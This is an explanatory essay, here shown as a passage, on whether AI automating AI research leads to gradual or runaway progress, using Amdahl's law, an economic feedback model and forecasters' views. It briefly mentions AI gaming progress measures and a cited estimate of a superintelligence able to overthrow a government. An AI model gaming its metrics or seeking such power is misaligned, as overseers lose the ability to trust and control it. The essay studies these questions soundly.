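| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

The top row explains much of the history. When AI can help with only a tenth of the work, the gains are small no matter how good it is at that tenth. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, affected only about 5% of a training run, so it could not have saved much.

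The gains are much larger when the last parts of the work are automated. If AI is ten times as fast as people, automating the first tenth of the work makes the project 10% faster, while automating the last tenth takes it from 5.3 to 10 times the original speed. A company could therefore automate its research at a steady rate and see little benefit for years, then a great deal at the end.

Aguirre's point that AI works much faster than people also depends on how much of the work people still do. Whether AI is 10 or 1,000 times as fast as people hardly matters while they still do half of the work, but it matters a great deal once they do none of it.

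The formula doesn't show whether AI will ever reach the bottom row. If AI can't learn to do the last 5% of the work, the speedup can never exceed a factor of 20. The human share may also grow, as it did at Anthropic when the extra code needed more review. But a company in a hurry might skip some human steps, such as careful review, and accept worse or riskier results.

### When does progress feed on itself?

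Even a tenfold speedup would only move research to a faster pace. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. Economists have a standard model of research that shows when this happens, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are at universities.

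In this model, the rate of discovery depends on how much research people or machines do and on how much they have already discovered. Earlier discoveries can help by providing better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas. In symbols,

rate of improvement in A = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of the software. It doubles when developers can build an equally capable model with half the computing. R is research effort, λ is how strongly extra effort speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

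growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

As long as β is above zero, research effort has to keep growing to hold progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues note that this has been true in industries from farming to semiconductors.

The ratio λ/β, which economists often call r, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. It becomes crucial once AI does the research. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and doubling software quality lets those chips do twice as much research. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

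Suppose λ is 1, so that doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery, and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

- If r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the last. The AI workforce has only doubled in the meantime, so the doubling takes 1.35 times as long. The first three doublings take 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months, and progress slows down.
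- If r is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.8 times as much research. The doubled workforce gets through it in 0.89 of the time. The first three doublings take 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months, and progress speeds up.

The table shows how many times the software has doubled after each year.

| Time since the start | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4 | 5.0 |
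| 3 years | 3.8 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 4 years | 4.5 | 8 | 17.9 |

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That is a good reason to expect a lower r, but ideas get harder to find in all three columns, and a runaway is still possible if r stays above 1.

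The first row is a problem for the argument from history. After a year, the three cases differ by about a third of a doubling, which would be hard to detect with today's measurements. The case that ends in a runaway begins as gradually as the others, so a gradual start can't tell us which case we are in. (With r at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after about 55 months. Something would obviously stop the process before then, but the model doesn't include it.)

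*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify from one generation of models to the next. This amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. But progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, so Anthropic's faster pace doesn't prove that runaway improvement has begun.

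### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback from public data. AI doesn't yet do all the research, so they had to include how much better models actually help researchers. By their condition, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or computing if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

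They set the return to research, r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To estimate how software affects capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

With these numbers, the condition holds if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

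To estimate how much each point has added to productivity, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that it makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration on their own.

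Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely exaggerated, and research needs more than people's work. With Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times instead of 4, the figure falls to about 6%.

But 9% is an average over 16 points. The early models in this period helped little and the later ones helped a lot, so the latest points are probably worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the loops are getting stronger. Part of their evidence is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

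The 15% threshold is uncertain too. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms across the whole of AI development become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right and research inputs still triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. The 9% figure would then be above the threshold and the 6% figure below it. The conclusion depends on numbers that companies could measure but mostly don't publish, and the paper calls for them to be published.

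METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than two months later. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill were two of its four authors, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. It is unclear whether what they saw at Anthropic changed their estimate of the feedback. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic's progress sped up while its staff and computing were also growing, and the paper is about what would happen if that growth stopped. The Anthropic staff who put their productivity gain at 12 times may not have reached the threshold, because they were using a newer model that presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which raises the threshold. METR also gave these polls very little weight.

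Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting runaway either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of building a model more than others, which could produce "growth spurts". Once AI has exhausted the gains in the parts it is good at, progress slows until it can help with the rest. For example, a kernel that runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can only double in speed, however capable the AI is. AI might also improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, without improving as much at the messier tasks that most of the economy depends on.

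### Can a shortage of computing stop a runaway?

The worked examples assume that AI researchers need only the chips they run on, but they also need computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

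How serious this is depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose it partly can, so that

research effort = labor^0.5 × computing^0.5

A hundred times the labor with the same computing then gives only ten times the research effort. In the feedback model, a runaway would require r to be above 2 instead of 1, so progress in the runaway example with r at 1.2 would slow down instead. If research needed labor and computing in fixed proportions, extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more chips. If labor could easily replace computing, the shortage of computing would hardly matter.

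Nobody has a good estimate of which is closest to the truth. Whitfill and co-author Cheryl Wu tried to work it out from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

Some evidence suggests that computing power matters a great deal. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If the best ideas help mainly in large training runs, a burst of new ideas without new chips would achieve less than past progress suggests. But researchers may have found ideas suited to large models because they knew computing power would keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different ideas, though we can't tell from the historical data whether they would find them.

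*Iron Makes Iron* mentions skeptics of METR's report who think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on computing, which is growing even faster than the models' capabilities. This is a less convincing explanation for the acceleration, because METR's data show that growth in training compute did not speed up. But spending could still explain progress as a whole.

The supply of computing may not set a hard limit, because AI can make better use of what there is. In Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human experts. More efficient training methods also reduce the computing each later experiment needs, at least when it doesn't have to be done at full size.

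Companies can also get more chips, because better models bring in more revenue and investment to pay for them. This is a separate feedback loop, but a slow one, because data centers take a long time to build. Shortages of power or money can also hold it back, as can local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of computing power is therefore a better reason to doubt a leap within weeks than to doubt rapid progress over several years.

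### The case for gradual change

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes a more careful argument than the simple one from history. In *Lossy self-improvement*, written for Interconnects soon after Karpathy released autoresearch, he agrees that AI is already improving AI and expects great changes in the next few years. But he thinks that in hindsight progress will look "more linear than exponential", because friction reduces the gains from each round of improvement.

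One source of friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. The agents in ParetoRSI-Gym had the same trouble.

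Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher benefits a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 a day, and hardly anyone could for 300. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. All four of Athanor's agents, for example, picked the same main source of data within an hour. Finally, people in a company have to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Lambert doubts they will leave those decisions to AI.

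Lambert has also seen automated research fall short of the hype. Many people were excited about AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace the best researchers soon.

METR's finding of a doubled pace is evidence that progress isn't linear, but it doesn't refute Lambert, because he predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. He expects an S-shaped curve, whose early part looks exponential, and thinks AI will run out of gains from refining the current way of building models before it finds a new one. A single fast year fits his view and the opposite one equally well. The better test is whether agents start to produce the kind of idea he thinks they can't.

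Drexler's argument that improvement is spread across a whole technology depends less on the limits of AI. It is a strong objection to the old picture of one program that rewrites itself and becomes superintelligent overnight. But it doesn't rule out the whole system speeding up. He expects a revolution once every bottleneck is gone, which corresponds to the last row of the Amdahl's law table.

### The case for a leap

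Yudkowsky expected little to happen until AI reached a certain level. In writing from 2007 that Interconnects quotes, he describes a "seed AI", designed to understand and modify itself. He says it starts to benefit from this ability only once it has some intelligence, and that true recursive self-improvement comes only after it has significant self-understanding and general intelligence. On this view, we should expect years of minor help from AI before a leap, so they are no evidence against one.

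This is a good reply to the argument from history, but if a long, uneventful record fits the theory, the record can't support it either. The theory also doesn't fit today's AI very well. Claude speeds up research at Anthropic by writing code and running experiments for people, without a deep understanding of its own workings. In the research model above, crossing the threshold does not by itself produce a leap, because with r just above 1, progress would speed up only slowly at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also ties the threshold to how the whole research process works, not to any particular level of capability in a model.

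Dwarkesh Patel, who raised the example of compilers with Karpathy in 2025, has changed his mind about how soon a leap might come. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks it could do so as early as 2027.

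His main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, by his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high school competition, and in 2025 they performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Someone who argued in 2023 that AI would remain a minor help to mathematicians, because it always had been, would soon have been wrong. However, this progress came from people training better models, not from AI improving itself.

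Patel thinks AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less to AI companies, which want methods that work and don't care much about theory. He also reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If so, some of the biggest leaps may be the sort of recombination that agents are good at. But the right combination is much easier to recognize afterward, and researchers at the time had many others to choose from.

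Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, objected that the hard part is finding a measure of progress that AI can improve without gaming it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several, including prediction error on unseen text and how quickly a model masters a new video game. Patel also describes a study he helped fund, which covered pretraining from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better network designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Ordinary AI researchers do that work, so Patel expects AI to take it over. He imagines a year with as much progress as between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

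That partly answers Wu, but not Lambert's point that a model with lower error can be no more useful. The comparison with mathematics also leaves out how hard it is to check an answer. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but finding out whether a training method works for the largest models may take an expensive training run. If AI research turns out to be slower than mathematics, this difference will probably be a large part of the reason.

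### A fast rise without a jump

People on both sides often use "gradual" to mean "slow", but a smooth rise can also be very fast. A discontinuity is a jump in AI from one level of capability to a much higher one, without passing through the levels in between.

The history counts against a sudden leap. AI has taken over research one task at a time, from adjusting settings to writing code to choosing experiments, and people could measure many of the steps. If that continues, we should see AI lead half of the research at a company before it leads all of it.

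A long history of AI help is much weaker evidence against a smooth but very fast rise. In the example with r at 1.2, the curve has no breaks, yet the software doubles more than five times in the last six months of the fourth year. At the original pace, that would have taken over two and a half years. This is fast enough to count as a sudden leap, even though someone watching closely would have seen it build up.

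Paul Christiano's views show that someone can expect AI to take off gradually and still expect very fast progress soon. Christiano co-invented the method of training models on human preferences and is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. For years he was known for arguing that takeoff would be gradual, because systems that speed up research a little should come before systems that speed it up enormously. Yet in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he sees a 1 in 3 chance that, unless developers slow down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) finds this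 picture remarkably close to what Christiano might have said ten years ago, except for the timing.

Estimates of the timing are very sensitive to small changes in the evidence. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from around 2030 to 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of that change but thinks some people are overreacting. He gives less than even odds that such a system will arrive in 2027, and warns that when progress is exponential, a slightly different rate of acceleration can change the date a lot. In the table for r, for example, raising r from 1 to 1.2 makes almost no difference in the first year but more than doubles the number of doublings by the fourth.

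The remaining disagreement is smaller than the labels "gradual" and "sudden" suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in late November, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague of Lifland's, discussed whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil, who doesn't expect full automation until around 2040, put it at about 20%.
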